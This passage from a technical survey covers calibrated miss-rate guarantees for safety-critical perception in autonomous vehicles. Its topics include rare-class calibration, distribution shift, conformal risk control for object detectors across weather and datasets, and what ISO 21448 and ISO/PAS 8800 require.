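Having too few rare examples also makes a guarantee hard to check. Saka (2026), in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, tested a system that predicts whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation. It decides clear cases automatically and sends the rest to a lawyer. Saka set a minimum accuracy for the automatic decisions on each class, with a permitted failure probability of 5%. Over 200 random splits of 1,000 cases into calibration and test halves, the system fell below the minimum in 1.5% of splits for the common class (violation) but in 46% for the rare class (no violation), which makes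 up about a tenth of the cases.

Saka blames the small number of rare cases in each calibration half. That can't be the whole explanation, because a valid method with too little data should automate nothing rather than fail more often, just as the umbrella algorithm sets no threshold when it has too little data. The search for the thresholds that settled the most cases probably contributed, because it favours thresholds that looked good by luck. The small test halves probably contributed too. If the system's true accuracy is 97% and it settles ten rare cases in a test half, it makes at least one error in 26% of splits, and a single error puts the observed accuracy below a 95% floor.

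Octadion and colleagues had the same problem with testing. With fewer than about 35 test examples per class, they could not show an improvement in worst-class coverage, even when they used the test labels to choose the thresholds. A driving team therefore needs rare examples for testing as well as for training, tuning and calibration.

### From a miss rate to the risk of a crash

When the classifier misses a wheelchair user, the car hits them only if they are in its path, the error lasts until it is too late to brake, and the wrong label makes the car behave dangerously. A certified miss limit of 5% therefore doesn't mean that the car hits one wheelchair user in twenty.

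How long an error lasts matters most in this chain, and a per-frame limit doesn't constrain it. Suppose the limit is 5%, the network misses 5% of frames, and a crash requires it to miss someone in ten consecutive frames. If misses were independent, the chance of missing all ten would be 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. If the network misses each person in either every frame or none, the chance is one in twenty. If each miss has a 90% chance of leading to another in the next frame, the chance is 0.05 × 0.9⁹, or about 2%.

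Engineers can avoid this ambiguity by defining a miss as a whole encounter in which the system fails to recognise the person in time to brake. The sample sizes in the zero-failure table then refer to encounters. But certifying a miss rate of at most one in a million would take about three million encounters with wheelchair users, without a single miss.

Records from cars in service are the obvious source for numbers of that size. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) examine what can be proved from such records about a monitor that allows or overrides the car's planned manoeuvre. They use conservative Bayesian inference, in which an assessor states only the prior beliefs that the evidence supports and calculates the lowest confidence consistent with them.

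In one example, the monitor makes about 900 billion classifications without an error and then makes one. An assessor who knows whether the error was a miss or a false alarm needs about ten trillion further error-free classifications to regain 95% confidence. An assessor who knows only that an error occurred would conclude that about a thousandth as many are enough. Leaving out the type of error therefore makes the monitor look better, even with a method designed to be cautious. Under weaker prior beliefs, the assessor who knows the type can't regain that confidence, however many error-free classifications follow. That assessor can't rule out that a reliable monitor almost never makes this type of error, so a single one counts heavily against reliability.

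For a rare class, the records must also include which class each error involved. Salako and Muhammad bound the chance of any error per classification. Like accuracy, this chance barely reflects how often the monitor fails on a rare class. They also say they have not linked their bounds to miles driven or to hazard rates for the whole vehicle.

They also tested what happens when an assessor doubts that successive classifications are independent. As a run of successes grows, confidence in the monitor rises at first but eventually falls towards zero, because an unreliable monitor can also produce a long run if driving conditions stay easy.

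## Which distribution shifts a guarantee survives

Every guarantee on the miss rate so far assumes that future critical inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration set, but driving conditions change. A distribution shift is a change in the data between calibration and use. Whether a limit on the miss rate still holds after a shift depends on which part of the data changes.

The table shows four cases in the running example. The classifier keeps its threshold of 0.355 throughout, and the critical class makes up 1% of inputs except in the second row.

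| Change after calibration | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 36% | 2.6% |
| Critical class becomes ten times rarer | 5% | 36% | 0.26% |
| Mean background score rises from 0 to 0.5 | 5% | 56% | 1.7% |
| Mean critical score falls from 2 to 1.5 | 12.6% | 36% | 2.4% |

### Changes outside the critical class

The second row is an example of label shift, where the classes become more or less common but the inputs within each class keep their distribution. The miss rate doesn't depend on how common the critical class is, so the umbrella algorithm's guarantee still holds. Rava and Gang prove the same for their method with abstention.

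Any fixed classifier keeps its miss rate and false alarm rate under label shift, whether engineers built it with a miss limit, cost weights, margins or plain cross-entropy. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) describes a standard method for estimating how common a class is in new data, which works under label shift because both rates carry over from the old data. The approaches differ only when someone recalculates the threshold after the class becomes rarer. This raises the miss rate under a fixed cost but not under a miss limit.

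The miss rate also stays unchanged when only the background changes, as in the third row. A car that moves to a city full of shopping trolleys and parked bicycles may brake far more often, but its classifier recognises the same share of wheelchair users.

Pure label shift is probably uncommon, because a new place usually also changes the mix of inputs within the critical class. Suppose again that one critical input in ten shows a half-hidden person and scores like background, and that the threshold gives an overall miss rate of 5%. If the half-hidden share doubles to 20%, the miss rate rises to 8.8%.

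### Changes within the critical class

In the last row of the table, critical inputs score half a point lower, as they might in rain. The size of this drop is hypothetical, but it raises the miss rate from 5% to 12.6%. Restoring the 5% limit would require a threshold of −0.145, with a false alarm rate of 56%.

The failure probability δ does not protect against the shift, because it covers only the chance of drawing an unrepresentative calibration set. The umbrella algorithm's extra margin helps a little, although it was not designed for shifts. With 200 calibration examples, the algorithm targets an average miss rate of 2.5%, which rises to about 7% after the shift. A larger calibration set removes most of that margin, so the miss rate after the shift moves closer to 12.6%.

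The change is also hard to notice in operation. Nearly all alarms come from background inputs, so the share of inputs that set off an alarm falls only from 36.7% to 36.6%.

### Reweighting the calibration examples

If the calibration set contains some rainy examples but too few, engineers can give them more weight. This works under covariate shift, where some kinds of input become more or less common but the probability of each label given the input stays the same. *Likelihood-Ratio Regularized Quantile Regression* (Joshi, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) gives a change of weather between calibration and driving as an example.

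Suppose that 10% of the critical calibration examples show rain, but that half of the critical inputs on the road will. The mean critical score is 2 in dry weather and 1.5 in rain. A threshold with a 5% miss rate on the calibration mix has a miss rate of 7.8% on the road. To correct this, each example gets a weight equal to the density ratio

w(x) = (density of x in use) / (density of x in calibration)

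which is 50/10 = 5 for rain and 50/90 = 0.56 for dry weather. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) introduced such weights for prediction sets, and Angelopoulos and colleagues extended them to other losses, including misses. For a new input x, their rule picks the highest threshold at which

(total weight of held-out misses + w(x)) / (total weight of held-out examples + w(x)) ≤ α

With 200 held-out examples, 20 of them in rain, the total weight is 200. For a new rainy input and a 5% limit, the misses can weigh at most 5.25, which allows one rainy miss or up to nine dry ones. Without weights, the rule would allow up to nine misses of any kind.

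Engineers can estimate the weights from unlabelled images of all classes because, under covariate shift, the ratio for critical inputs equals the ratio for all inputs times a constant, which cancels in the formula. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses the same scheme for label shift, with weights that depend on the class. For a bound on one class's miss rate, those weights are all equal, which also shows that label shift needs no correction.

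Weighting cannot make up for missing data. If only one of the 200 examples showed rain, its weight would be 100, and so would the weight of a new rainy input. The left side of the rule would then be at least 100/300 even with no misses, so the classifier would have to raise an alarm for every rainy input. *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) gives the general condition under which this happens. With no rainy examples, the ratio for rain is infinite and the method cannot be used.

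This rule controls only the expected miss rate. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) compares ways to get a high-probability guarantee. The simplest keeps each calibration example with a probability proportional to its weight, so that the kept examples resemble a sample from the new conditions. Of the 200 examples, it would keep all 20 rainy ones and about 20 of the 180 dry ones, for a total of about 40. The umbrella algorithm needs at least 59 for a 5% limit.

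Pournaderi's method keeps every example with its weight and tightens the limit instead. If no weight exceeds 4, and α and δ are both 5%, his simpler bound needs at least 1,100 examples to give a usable threshold. A sharper version does better when the large weights affect few inputs. In his example, a subgroup grows from 0.05% of the data to 1%, which gives its members a weight of about 21. The weighting then reduces precision about as much as cutting the calibration set to a fifth, rather than a twenty-first, because the subgroup still makes up less than 5% of the inputs in use.

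### Estimating the ratio for images

Nobody knows the density of camera images, so engineers have to estimate the ratio. They usually train a second classifier to tell images from the two settings apart. If it is trained on equal numbers of images from each setting and gives an image a probability p of coming from the new one, the estimated ratio is p/(1 − p).

Joshi and colleagues tested this on microscope images of cells from 14 laboratory experiments, treating each experiment in turn as the new setting. The methods produced prediction sets that should contain the true label 90% of the time. The table shows how far the actual share was from 90% on average, whether above or below.

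| Method | Average deviation, percentage points |
|---|---|
| No correction | 5.36 |
| Worst-case method | 5.25 |
| Weighting by the estimated ratio | 4.03 |
| Weighting combined with a model of the scores | 2.62 |
| Joshi and colleagues' method | 1.56 |

Weighting removed only a quarter of the error. Joshi and colleagues learn a threshold that varies from image to image, which avoids estimating the ratio for each image. A penalty pulls the threshold towards the shape of the true ratio. Computing this penalty requires only averages over unlabelled images from each setting, which are much easier to estimate. Their guarantee is approximate, and because it covers all classes together, it would not limit the miss rate of a rare class.

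Errors in the weights carry over to the miss rate. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, show that for a fixed threshold, the estimated miss rate can be wrong by as much as the average absolute error in the weights. They leave a finite-sample guarantee with estimated weights to future work. Pournaderi proves a high-probability guarantee for estimated weights, but the miss rate can exceed the limit by an unknown amount. However, only errors related to the score affect the miss rate. For example, an error that depends only on the colour of the sky has no effect if that colour is unrelated to the scores.

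A new camera is harder to handle than a change in the weather. If its images have a noise pattern that the old camera never produced, the second classifier can separate the old images from the new ones perfectly. The old images then get weights near zero, although wheelchair users may look much the same in both sets.

### Adding the size of the shift to the limit

Another approach limits the size of the shift but allows any kind. As with thresholds calibrated on synthetic images, the miss rate can rise by at most the total variation distance d between the old and new distributions of critical scores, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. In the running example, when the critical mean falls from 2 to 1.5, d is 0.197. The guaranteed limit on the miss rate therefore rises from 5% to 24.7%, although the actual miss rate is 12.6%. Angelopoulos and colleagues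 give a looser bound that adds up the distances between the new input and every calibration example. With 200 examples the sum would be 39, which is no use as a bound because a miss rate can't exceed 1. A single distance is enough when the calibration examples all come from one distribution and are independent of the new input.

*CRC-Screen* (Hasan, 2026) shows how large the extra term can get. The system checks orders for synthetic DNA and flags those that could produce toxins. Hasan calibrated it for a 5% miss limit and tested it on toxins from ten groups of organisms, leaving each group out of training and calibration in turn. The estimated distances ran from 0.19 to 0.44, so the guaranteed limit on the miss rate rose to between 24% and 49%. The system missed none of the toxins, but each group had only 5 to 29. The guaranteed limits are approximate because Hasan estimated the distances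 from histograms.

The bound is useful only for very small shifts. In the running example, lowering the critical mean by 0.1 adds 4 percentage points to the limit, although it would raise a miss rate of 1% only to 1.3%. An engineer with enough labelled critical examples from the new conditions to measure d could also calibrate on them directly.

### Known conditions and worst cases

Calibrating a separate threshold for each known condition requires no density ratios. In the running example, the car would use a threshold of 0.355 in dry weather and −0.145 in rain, which keeps the false alarm rate at 36% on dry days. The car has to recognise which condition it is in. If it can't do so reliably, it can always use the lowest threshold, which meets the limit in every condition and therefore in any mix of them.

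Setting a separate limit on the miss rate for each condition requires more data. If the conditions are dry daylight, night, rain, fog and snow, a 5% limit needs at least 59 people in each, or 295 in total. For all five limits to hold at once with 95% probability, each condition needs 90 people, or 450 in total. Combinations such as rain at night need their own examples.

*Automatically Adaptive Conformal Risk Control* (2024) extends this idea to groups that overlap, such as "rain" and "night". Its guarantee on the expected loss is equivalent to a guarantee over every covariate shift whose density ratio is a weighted sum of features the engineer chose beforehand.

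A limit can also cover a whole set of shifts without the engineer knowing which one will occur. If the density ratio never exceeds B, then no critical input becomes more than B times as common, and

new miss rate ≤ B × old miss rate

Calibrating to α/B therefore keeps the miss rate within α under every such shift. If rain makes up 10% of the calibration examples and could make up anything from none to all of the inputs on the road, B is 10. A 5% limit then requires calibrating to 0.5%, which takes at least 598 examples. About 60 of these would show rain, almost exactly the number that separate calibration needs for rain alone. However, even with known distributions, the false alarm rate would be 75%, compared with 56% for a threshold that meets the limit in pure rain.

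The bound B has to be justified, because some shifts have no finite bound. In the running example, if all the calibration examples were dry and all the inputs in use were rainy, the density ratio would grow without limit as the score falls, so no finite B would cover the shift.

Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a different worst case, in which someone may alter each input within stated bounds, such as changing every pixel by up to a fixed amount. The method counts a calibration example as missed if any permitted alteration would make the classifier miss it. An engineer could use simulated rain of every strength as the permitted alterations, but the guarantee would then extend to real rain only if real rain changed images in one of the simulated ways.

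### Learning from a related setting

A team that moves to a new city usually has a lot of labelled data from the old one (the source) and a little from the new one (the target). In *Neyman-Pearson Classification under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift*, Kalan, Neugut and colleagues (2025) use the two datasets to train a classifier when both the critical class and the background have changed. Earlier methods of this kind allowed only the background to change.

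The difficulty is that a classifier with a 5% miss rate in the source may have a much higher one in the target, or a much lower one. If wheelchair users are harder to recognise in the old city, the best classifier for the new city might miss 8% of them there, and a 5% limit on source misses would rule it out. The method therefore works out a suitable source limit from the data, in two stages:

1. Find all the classifiers that meet the miss limit on the target examples, within a tolerance, and whose false alarms there are close to the lowest possible. Then find the smallest source limit, no lower than α, that at least one of them meets, and discard those that exceed it.
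2. Among the remaining classifiers, look for one whose false alarms are close to the lowest in both source and target. If there is none, choose the one with the fewest false alarms in the target.

Stage one uses the source's critical examples to remove classifiers that seem to meet the limit only because the target sample is small. Stage two uses the source's background examples to reduce false alarms, but ignores those examples if they conflict with the target data.

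The guarantee is that, with high probability, the target miss rate is at most

α + 2C/√n

where n is the number of labelled critical examples from the target and C is a constant. If the source is closely related to the target, the bound can be lower. If the source is useless, the method does about as well as one that uses only target data. The limit strictly applies to a smooth substitute for the miss count. The substitute is never smaller than the miss count, so the real miss rate obeys the same bound, but the classifier may be more cautious than necessary.

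The formula guarantees very little for a rare class. The theorem requires C/√n to be at most 7α/16, which is 2.2% for a 5% limit. With the stated constant, meeting this requirement takes about 85,000 labelled critical examples from the target, even for the simplest possible set of classifiers and a 5% failure probability, and the guaranteed miss rate would then be 9.4%. The umbrella algorithm can certify a 5% miss rate with 59 critical examples.

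The method may still be useful for training. Kalan and colleagues tested it on detecting heavy rain in climate records, with different locations as source and target. They used 40 labelled target examples per class, between 50 and 950 source examples per class, and a 10% limit on one class's error rate. When the source was informative, that error rate stayed close to 10%, while a network trained only on target data exceeded the limit by more and made more errors on the other class. When the source was uninformative, the method did about as well as training on target data alone. The theorem doesn't apply with only 40 examples, so these results are empirical and carry no guarantee. A driving team could train this way and then set the threshold with the umbrella algorithm on separate critical examples from the new city.

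### Why an unseen condition cannot be certified

All these repairs use either labelled critical examples from the new condition or an assumption that connects the new condition to the old one. Without either, no method can guarantee a useful limit on the miss rate, even with unlimited unlabelled images.

Suppose a car enters fog for the first time. It records 100 critical inputs, of which the classifier misses five. It also records ten dim shapes with low scores. If the shapes are bushes, the miss rate is 5/100, or 5%. If they are wheelchair users whom the classifier also missed, it is 15/110, or 13.6%. The images and scores are identical in both cases, so no calculation based on them can distinguish the two. Raising an alarm for all ten shapes is safe either way, but it causes ten needless alarms if they are bushes.

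*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this argument for prediction sets. The proof constructs two possible worlds with the same labelled source data and the same unlabelled target inputs, but different correct thresholds for one class. Any method that protects the class in both worlds, even one that randomises its decisions, must include unnecessary labels in its prediction sets in one of them.

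*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) shows that knowing the shift is either label shift or covariate shift also isn't enough. Suppose that in the running example, engineers calibrate where 10% of inputs are critical, then move to a city where the unlabelled scores look exactly as they would if 1% were critical. Under label shift, 1% of inputs are critical and the miss rate is still 5%. Under covariate shift, the same scores mean that 6.3% of inputs are critical and the classifier misses 8.6% of them.

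Real shifts are rarely as hard to handle as the ones in these proofs. Garg and colleagues also propose predicting accuracy in a new setting from the network's confidence on unlabelled inputs, and their predictions were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But the method predicts overall accuracy, which barely reflects performance on a rare class, and their own theorem shows that it must fail under some shifts. Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Beyond Discrepancy*, assume a particular link between source and target and work out when source data are enough, when unlabelled target data are also needed, and when labelled target data are necessary. An engineer can rely on such results only as far as the assumed link holds, and unlabelled images alone cannot confirm that it does.

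Labelled examples from the new condition show whether the guarantee still holds there. Han and colleagues propose an audit that uses such examples to set a threshold for each class, with the same binomial calculation as the umbrella algorithm. For ten classes, with a 5% limit on each and a 5% failure probability overall, the audit needs at least 117 labelled examples per class. A manufacturer that wants a miss limit for wheelchair users in fog therefore has to collect labelled footage of wheelchair users in fog or keep its cars off the road in fog.

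## Tests on road-scene detectors across weather, distance and dataset

*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) tests camera thresholds in bad weather and at night. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026) tests lidar thresholds at different distances, in rain and across datasets. Both papers examine whether a threshold chosen under one condition still meets its limit under another. They study detectors, which have to find objects as well as classify them, and this changes what counts as a miss.

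### Misses that no threshold can recover

A detector proposes many boxes per image, each with a class and a confidence score. Non-maximum suppression deletes boxes that overlap a higher-scoring one, and a threshold then removes boxes with low scores. Counting misses requires a rule for matching the remaining boxes to real objects. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A match commonly requires an IoU of at least 0.5.

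If the annotated box around a pedestrian is 40 pixels wide, a predicted box of the same size that is 10 pixels to one side has an IoU of 30/50, or 0.6, which counts as a detection. At 15 pixels the IoU falls to 25/55, or 0.45, and the prediction counts as both a miss and a false alarm. Datasets also use different matching rules. KITTI requires an IoU of 0.7 for cars, while nuScenes uses the distance between box centres. A limit on a detector's miss rate therefore means little unless the matching rule is stated.

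Some objects never get a matching box, whatever the threshold. If f is the share of such objects and m the miss rate among the rest, then

total miss rate = f + (1 − f)m

No threshold can bring this below f. Taylor and colleagues found that f was 11–18% in their driving images, even when they kept every box with a score of at least 0.001, so no threshold could have met a 10% limit. They also describe an earlier method for railway signals, which kept the threshold fixed and enlarged the boxes until they covered enough of each signal. Two of the three detectors in that study could not reach the limit, because enlarging boxes does not help when an image has no boxes.

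A miss limit just above f, the share of critical objects that never get a box, can be met, but only with many more false alarms. In the running example, a 20% miss limit gives a false alarm rate of 12% if every critical object gets a box. If 15% never get one, the threshold may miss only 5.9% of the others, and the false alarm rate rises to 33%.

### Sequential conformal risk control

Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, extended conformal risk control to detectors. Their method, SeqCRC, leaves the network unchanged and uses a set of calibration images to make three adjustments, each with its own limit:

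1. Lower the confidence threshold until the detector keeps enough boxes. In one version, the loss for an image is the shortfall of boxes as a share of the objects in it.
2. Enlarge the kept boxes until they cover enough of the objects they match.
3. Attach a set of labels to each box, starting with the most probable, until enough of the sets contain the true class.

Steps 2 and 3 reuse the images that set the threshold in step 1, which would normally undermine the guarantee. Andéol and colleagues solve this by using two thresholds. With 2,500 images and a 2% limit on the first loss, the losses can total at most 49.02 under the more cautious threshold and 50.02 under the other. The detector uses the more cautious threshold in operation, but steps 2 and 3 use the other, which keeps fewer boxes. This makes the margins and label sets slightly larger than they might need to be.

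An extra box can also make the result worse if it is matched to an object in place of a box that covered the object better. The loss can then rise as the threshold falls, which violates an assumption of conformal risk control. The method therefore replaces the loss with an upper bound that never rises as the threshold falls.

The main test used COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, with 2,500 images for calibration and 2,500 for testing. The limits on loss were 2% for the number of boxes, 5% for location and 5% for labels, which together guarantee a combined location and label loss of at most 10%. With the detector YOLOv8x, the loss for the number of boxes was 1.9%, at 11.7 boxes per image, and the combined loss stayed within its limit.

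Meeting the limits doesn't make the output useful. With another detector, DETR, the results depended heavily on how the method paired boxes with objects:

| Pairing based on | Enlargement of box sides | Labels per box |
|---|---|---|
| Box position | 1.06 times | 44 |
| Class probability | 15 times | 1.04 |
| A mixture of the two | 1.4 times | 8.7 |
| A variant of IoU | 29 times | 47 |

A box with 44 possible labels gives a planner almost no information about what the object is. Step 1 also does not check that the boxes are in the right places. Four boxes around one lorry satisfy the count for an image of four pedestrians, and step 2 then has to stretch them to cover the pedestrians. The method also sets no limit on false alarms.

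Taylor and colleagues reran four of the YOLOv8x configurations. They closely reproduced the box counts and label sets, but their boxes needed far less enlargement, 1.30 times instead of 3.87 in one case. They traced the difference to code that misplaces boxes when it processes images of different sizes together. In their check, this error lowered average precision from 45.1 to 10.7. The published figures probably include the error, although the evidence comes from a rerun of one configuration on a small subset. The original test still met its limits because calibration enlarged the misplaced boxes until they covered the objects, which shows that a detector can meet a conformal limit while performing poorly.

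### One threshold in fog and at night

For their weather tests, Taylor and colleagues kept only step 1 and replaced the box count with the share of objects in each image that have no matching box. They used YOLOv8x trained on COCO and not retrained for bad weather. The images came from DAWN, a set of about 1,000 real traffic scenes in fog, rain, sand and snow, and from BDD100K, a large driving dataset that they sorted by weather and time of day. The miss limit was 20%.

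With one threshold for all of DAWN, the detector missed 25.1% of objects in fog, and it exceeded the 20% limit there in 98% of 200 random splits of the data. The guarantee covers only the mix of conditions, so this result doesn't contradict it. Fog makes up about 29% of the images, so the whole set can average 20% if the detector misses about 18% in the other three conditions.

Setting a separate threshold for each DAWN condition brought every miss rate to between 18.8% and 19.4%, at 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. The rates are slightly below 20% mainly because conformal risk control counts the next image as a complete miss. With 100 calibration images, that lowers the target to 19.2%.

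Night images were much harder. A threshold set on clear days in BDD100K missed 28–36% of objects at night, well above the 20% limit. Thresholds set on night images brought the miss rate back within the limit, but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. This is probably partly because the limit is so close to the share of objects the detector never finds. If that share is between 11% and 18%, the threshold can reject only 2–10% of the remaining objects to stay within the limit.

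The averages are per image, so a crowded scene counts no more than a street with one pedestrian. If a detector misses the only person in one image and one of 20 cars in another, it has missed 2 of 21 objects, or 9.5%, but its average miss rate per image is 52.5%. Andéol and colleagues prefer to average by image because it requires only that the images be independent, not the objects within them.

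A change of dataset can also raise the miss rate. Taylor and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Oksuz, Joy and Dokania tuned a detector's thresholds on one driving dataset and tested it on another. The detector missed 58.1% of the objects in the second dataset, but only 13.2% of its boxes were false. An engineer who checked only the boxes that reached the planner would have thought the detector was working fairly well.

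### Choosing a price for each miss

Meeting the miss limit required accepting 117 false alarms per image. Taylor and colleagues propose that the user instead choose λ, the number of false alarms that count as much as one miss. The detector then applies the cost rule to each box, keeping it if its probability p of showing a real object is at least 1/(1 + λ). A simpler version uses a single score threshold, chosen to minimise the number of false alarms plus λ times the number of misses on the training images.

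To estimate p, they trained a set of small decision trees on 3.34 million boxes from 21,831 BDD100K images. The trees use the detector's class probabilities and features such as box size and how crowded the surroundings are. Tuning the detector for the best F₁ score, a common practice, corresponds to a λ of about 1.8, which is equivalent to treating one missed object as being as bad as about 1.8 false alarms.

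The estimated probabilities were accurate on new BDD100K images, with an average error of 0.11 percentage points, but too low on DAWN fog images. At λ = 10 the cut-off is 9.1%, yet in fog 17% of the boxes with estimates near that value were real. Discarding such a box has an expected loss of 1.7 units, against 0.83 for keeping it. In fog, the rule therefore discards boxes that it should keep under the user's chosen λ.

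At a fixed λ, setting a separate threshold for each weather condition changed the total cost by no more than about 3%, so a car that minimizes this cost gains almost nothing from knowing the weather. A car that must keep its miss rate below a limit may still need to know the weather, because minimizing cost lets the miss rate rise at night, when avoiding a miss takes more false alarms.

As of November 2026, the main comparison between the per-box rule and a single threshold was only planned, as was the step that would add a guarantee on misses. In that step, conformal risk control would find the smallest λ that meets the miss limit in each condition, and the car would use the larger of that value and the user's. A larger λ never adds misses, so the limit would hold on average for new images from the same condition. But wherever the limit required a larger λ than the user's, the user's λ would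 have no effect, and the limit would again determine the number of false alarms.

### Moving a lidar threshold

Patel and Jung limit the share of wrong detections among those the detector accepts, averaged over frames. This is one minus precision, and limiting it does not limit the number of missed cars. Their design is still useful here because it directly tests whether a threshold transfers.

Their detector combines four lidar networks that started training from different random values. It reports a car only if at least three of the four propose one in roughly the same place. They calculated its uncertainty in two ways, from how much the boxes disagree in position and size, and from how low the networks' average confidence is. The test has three steps:

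1. Use Learn then Test to choose an uncertainty threshold in one condition, with a failure probability of 5%. The detector rejects cars above the threshold.
2. Apply the same threshold to separate data from another condition.
3. Calculate a 95% interval for the share of wrong detections there. If the whole interval is within the limit, the target holds in the new condition. If the whole interval is above the limit, the target fails. Otherwise the test leaves the question open.

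They transferred thresholds in both directions between near and far distance, between clear weather and rain, and between KITTI and nuScenes. Switching datasets also changed the detector, since each dataset had its own. They fixed limits of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% in advance, and added limits of 5% and 10% for exploration. No threshold qualified at 0.1% or 0.01%, where even error-free data would have to include at least 2,995 frames. The other limits gave 240 outcomes across the transfers, uncertainty measures and five random splits of the data.

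Counting every frame as independent gave 168 clear outcomes out of 240. At the 1% limit, the one move that failed in all five splits took the box-disagreement threshold from nuScenes to KITTI. At the 10% limit, moves from near to far and from clear weather to rain failed in at least four of five splits for at least one uncertainty measure. The reverse moves met that limit every time.

But frames from one recording aren't independent. When Patel and Jung counted whole recordings instead, only 5 of the 240 outcomes were clear, all of them successes on nuScenes at the 10% limit. A 1% limit requires at least 299 recordings to choose a threshold and 368 more to test it, but the nuScenes validation set has only 150, of which 24 show rain in daylight. The failures counted by frame therefore suggest a problem but don't prove one at the stated error rate. They recurred when Patel and Jung kept each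 recording entirely in one part of the data, so overlap between the parts doesn't explain them.

The thresholds that met the 1% limit after a move to different data kept at most 29% of the correct detections, and some kept almost none. A frame with no accepted cars counts as free of errors, so a detector that reports almost nothing meets the limit.

Before any threshold was applied, the detections matched 86% of annotated cars on KITTI and 40% on nuScenes. If a threshold kept 29% of those matches on each dataset, the planner would receive about 25% of the annotated cars on KITTI and 12% on nuScenes. Patel and Jung conclude that a safety argument based on such a threshold also needs a limit on missed objects.

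### Why the AUC did not reveal the failure in rain

Researchers often judge an uncertainty measure by its AUC, here the chance that a random wrong detection gets a higher uncertainty than a random correct one. Thresholds failed after all four moves in this table, but the AUC fell only for the moves to far distance:

| Move | AUC | Share of all detections that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI | 0.915 to 0.845 | 34% to 76% |
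| Near to far, nuScenes | 0.729 to 0.655 | 19% to 51% |
| Clear to rain, nuScenes | 0.844 to 0.856 | 33% to 42% |
| nuScenes to KITTI | 0.749 to 0.905 | 35% to 55% |

The AUC compares one wrong detection with one correct one, so it doesn't depend on how many of each there are. In clear weather, wrong detections made up 33% of all detections but 12% of the accepted ones. A wrong detection was therefore about 0.28 times as likely to pass the threshold as a correct one. If the same ratio applies in rain, where 42% of detections are wrong, their share among the accepted ones should be

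0.42 × 0.28 / (0.42 × 0.28 + 0.58) ≈ 17%

In the rainy recordings, the threshold separated right from wrong detections about as well as in the clear ones, but there were more wrong detections. The average over frames, which the limit applies to, rose even more, from 9% to the 17% that Patel and Jung measured, because the wrong detections were also spread differently over the frames. Rain may not be the cause of either change, since the rainy recordings also differ from the clear ones in location and traffic.

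A threshold suited to nuScenes didn't transfer to KITTI, even though the AUC was higher on KITTI. Correct detections had a median box disagreement of 0.23 on nuScenes and 0.12 on KITTI, so the threshold was too lenient on KITTI. It accepted about 25% of the wrong detections there, compared with 8% on nuScenes. The AUC depends only on the order of the values, so it doesn't detect a shift in all of them.

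These failures don't necessarily mean that a limit on misses would fail too. In rain, the threshold rejected nearly the same share of correct detections as in clear weather, so a limit on that share would probably have held. A threshold on box disagreement set on KITTI and used on nuScenes met the 1% limit on wrong detections, but it rejected almost every correct detection, so it would have failed any reasonable limit on misses.

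### What the safety standards ask for

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), or ISO 21448, covers hazards caused by inadequate specification or performance, such as a detector missing people in fog. As Patel and Jung explain, it requires the remaining risk to meet acceptance criteria for the whole vehicle. Manufacturers must also evaluate how the system responds to triggering conditions, the specific conditions in a scenario that set off a hazardous reaction. Rain and long distance are plausible examples. But the standard's example of a statistical argument assumes a single environment and does not establish whether the argument holds in others. A new edition was at the working-draft stage in July 2026.

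ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends this to components that use AI. It gives no general figure for an acceptable miss rate. According to its introduction, applications vary too widely and the technology changes too fast for detailed requirements on processes or products. Manufacturers instead have to build a safety argument for each project. If a component meets its safety requirements in only part of its input space, they must report this to the team responsible for the larger system. This would apply to a detector that meets its miss limit by day but not at night. The document also treats nearly identical frames in the training and test data as a lack of independence between the two sets.

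Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through an example in which a detector must find stop signs in 95% of frames where one stands within 80 metres on the car's planned path. Hawkins translates this and two other requirements into a mean average precision of at least 0.90. That figure covers many thresholds, so it doesn't fix the miss rate at the threshold the car will use. Hawkins does say developers must justify the translation.

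Hawkins's example lists six features, including rain, fog, glare and damage to the sign, each with three or four levels. These form 1,728 combinations, and the data must represent every viable one. If all were viable, certifying a 5% miss limit in each would take 59 stop signs per combination, or about 102,000 in total. The example dataset has about 52,000 images for 43 kinds of sign. Hawkins uses synthetic images to fill the shortage in heavy rain and merges rare wildlife warning signs into a single class. Neither step supports a guarantee for real signs of one rare kind in heavy rain.

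### When the car has to recognise the condition

Separate thresholds help only if the car can select the right one. Every lidar box includes a distance, and a clock and a position are enough to tell night from day. Weather is harder to determine. Taylor and colleagues tried to estimate it from camera images, but their estimators could not single out fog, the one DAWN condition in which the common threshold failed.

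When the car misclassifies rain as dry weather, the threshold for rain must miss fewer critical inputs to keep the overall miss rate within its limit. In the running example, the threshold for dry weather misses 12.6% of critical inputs in rain. Suppose the car applies it to 20% of those inputs. To keep the overall miss rate in rain at 5%, the threshold for rain can miss only 3.1% of the rest, which raises its false alarm rate from 56% to 64%. If the car misclassifies the weather for more than about 40% of critical inputs in rain, no threshold for rain can keep the miss rate at 5%. The calculation assumes that the car misclassifies the weather equally often for easy and difficult inputs, which may not be true.

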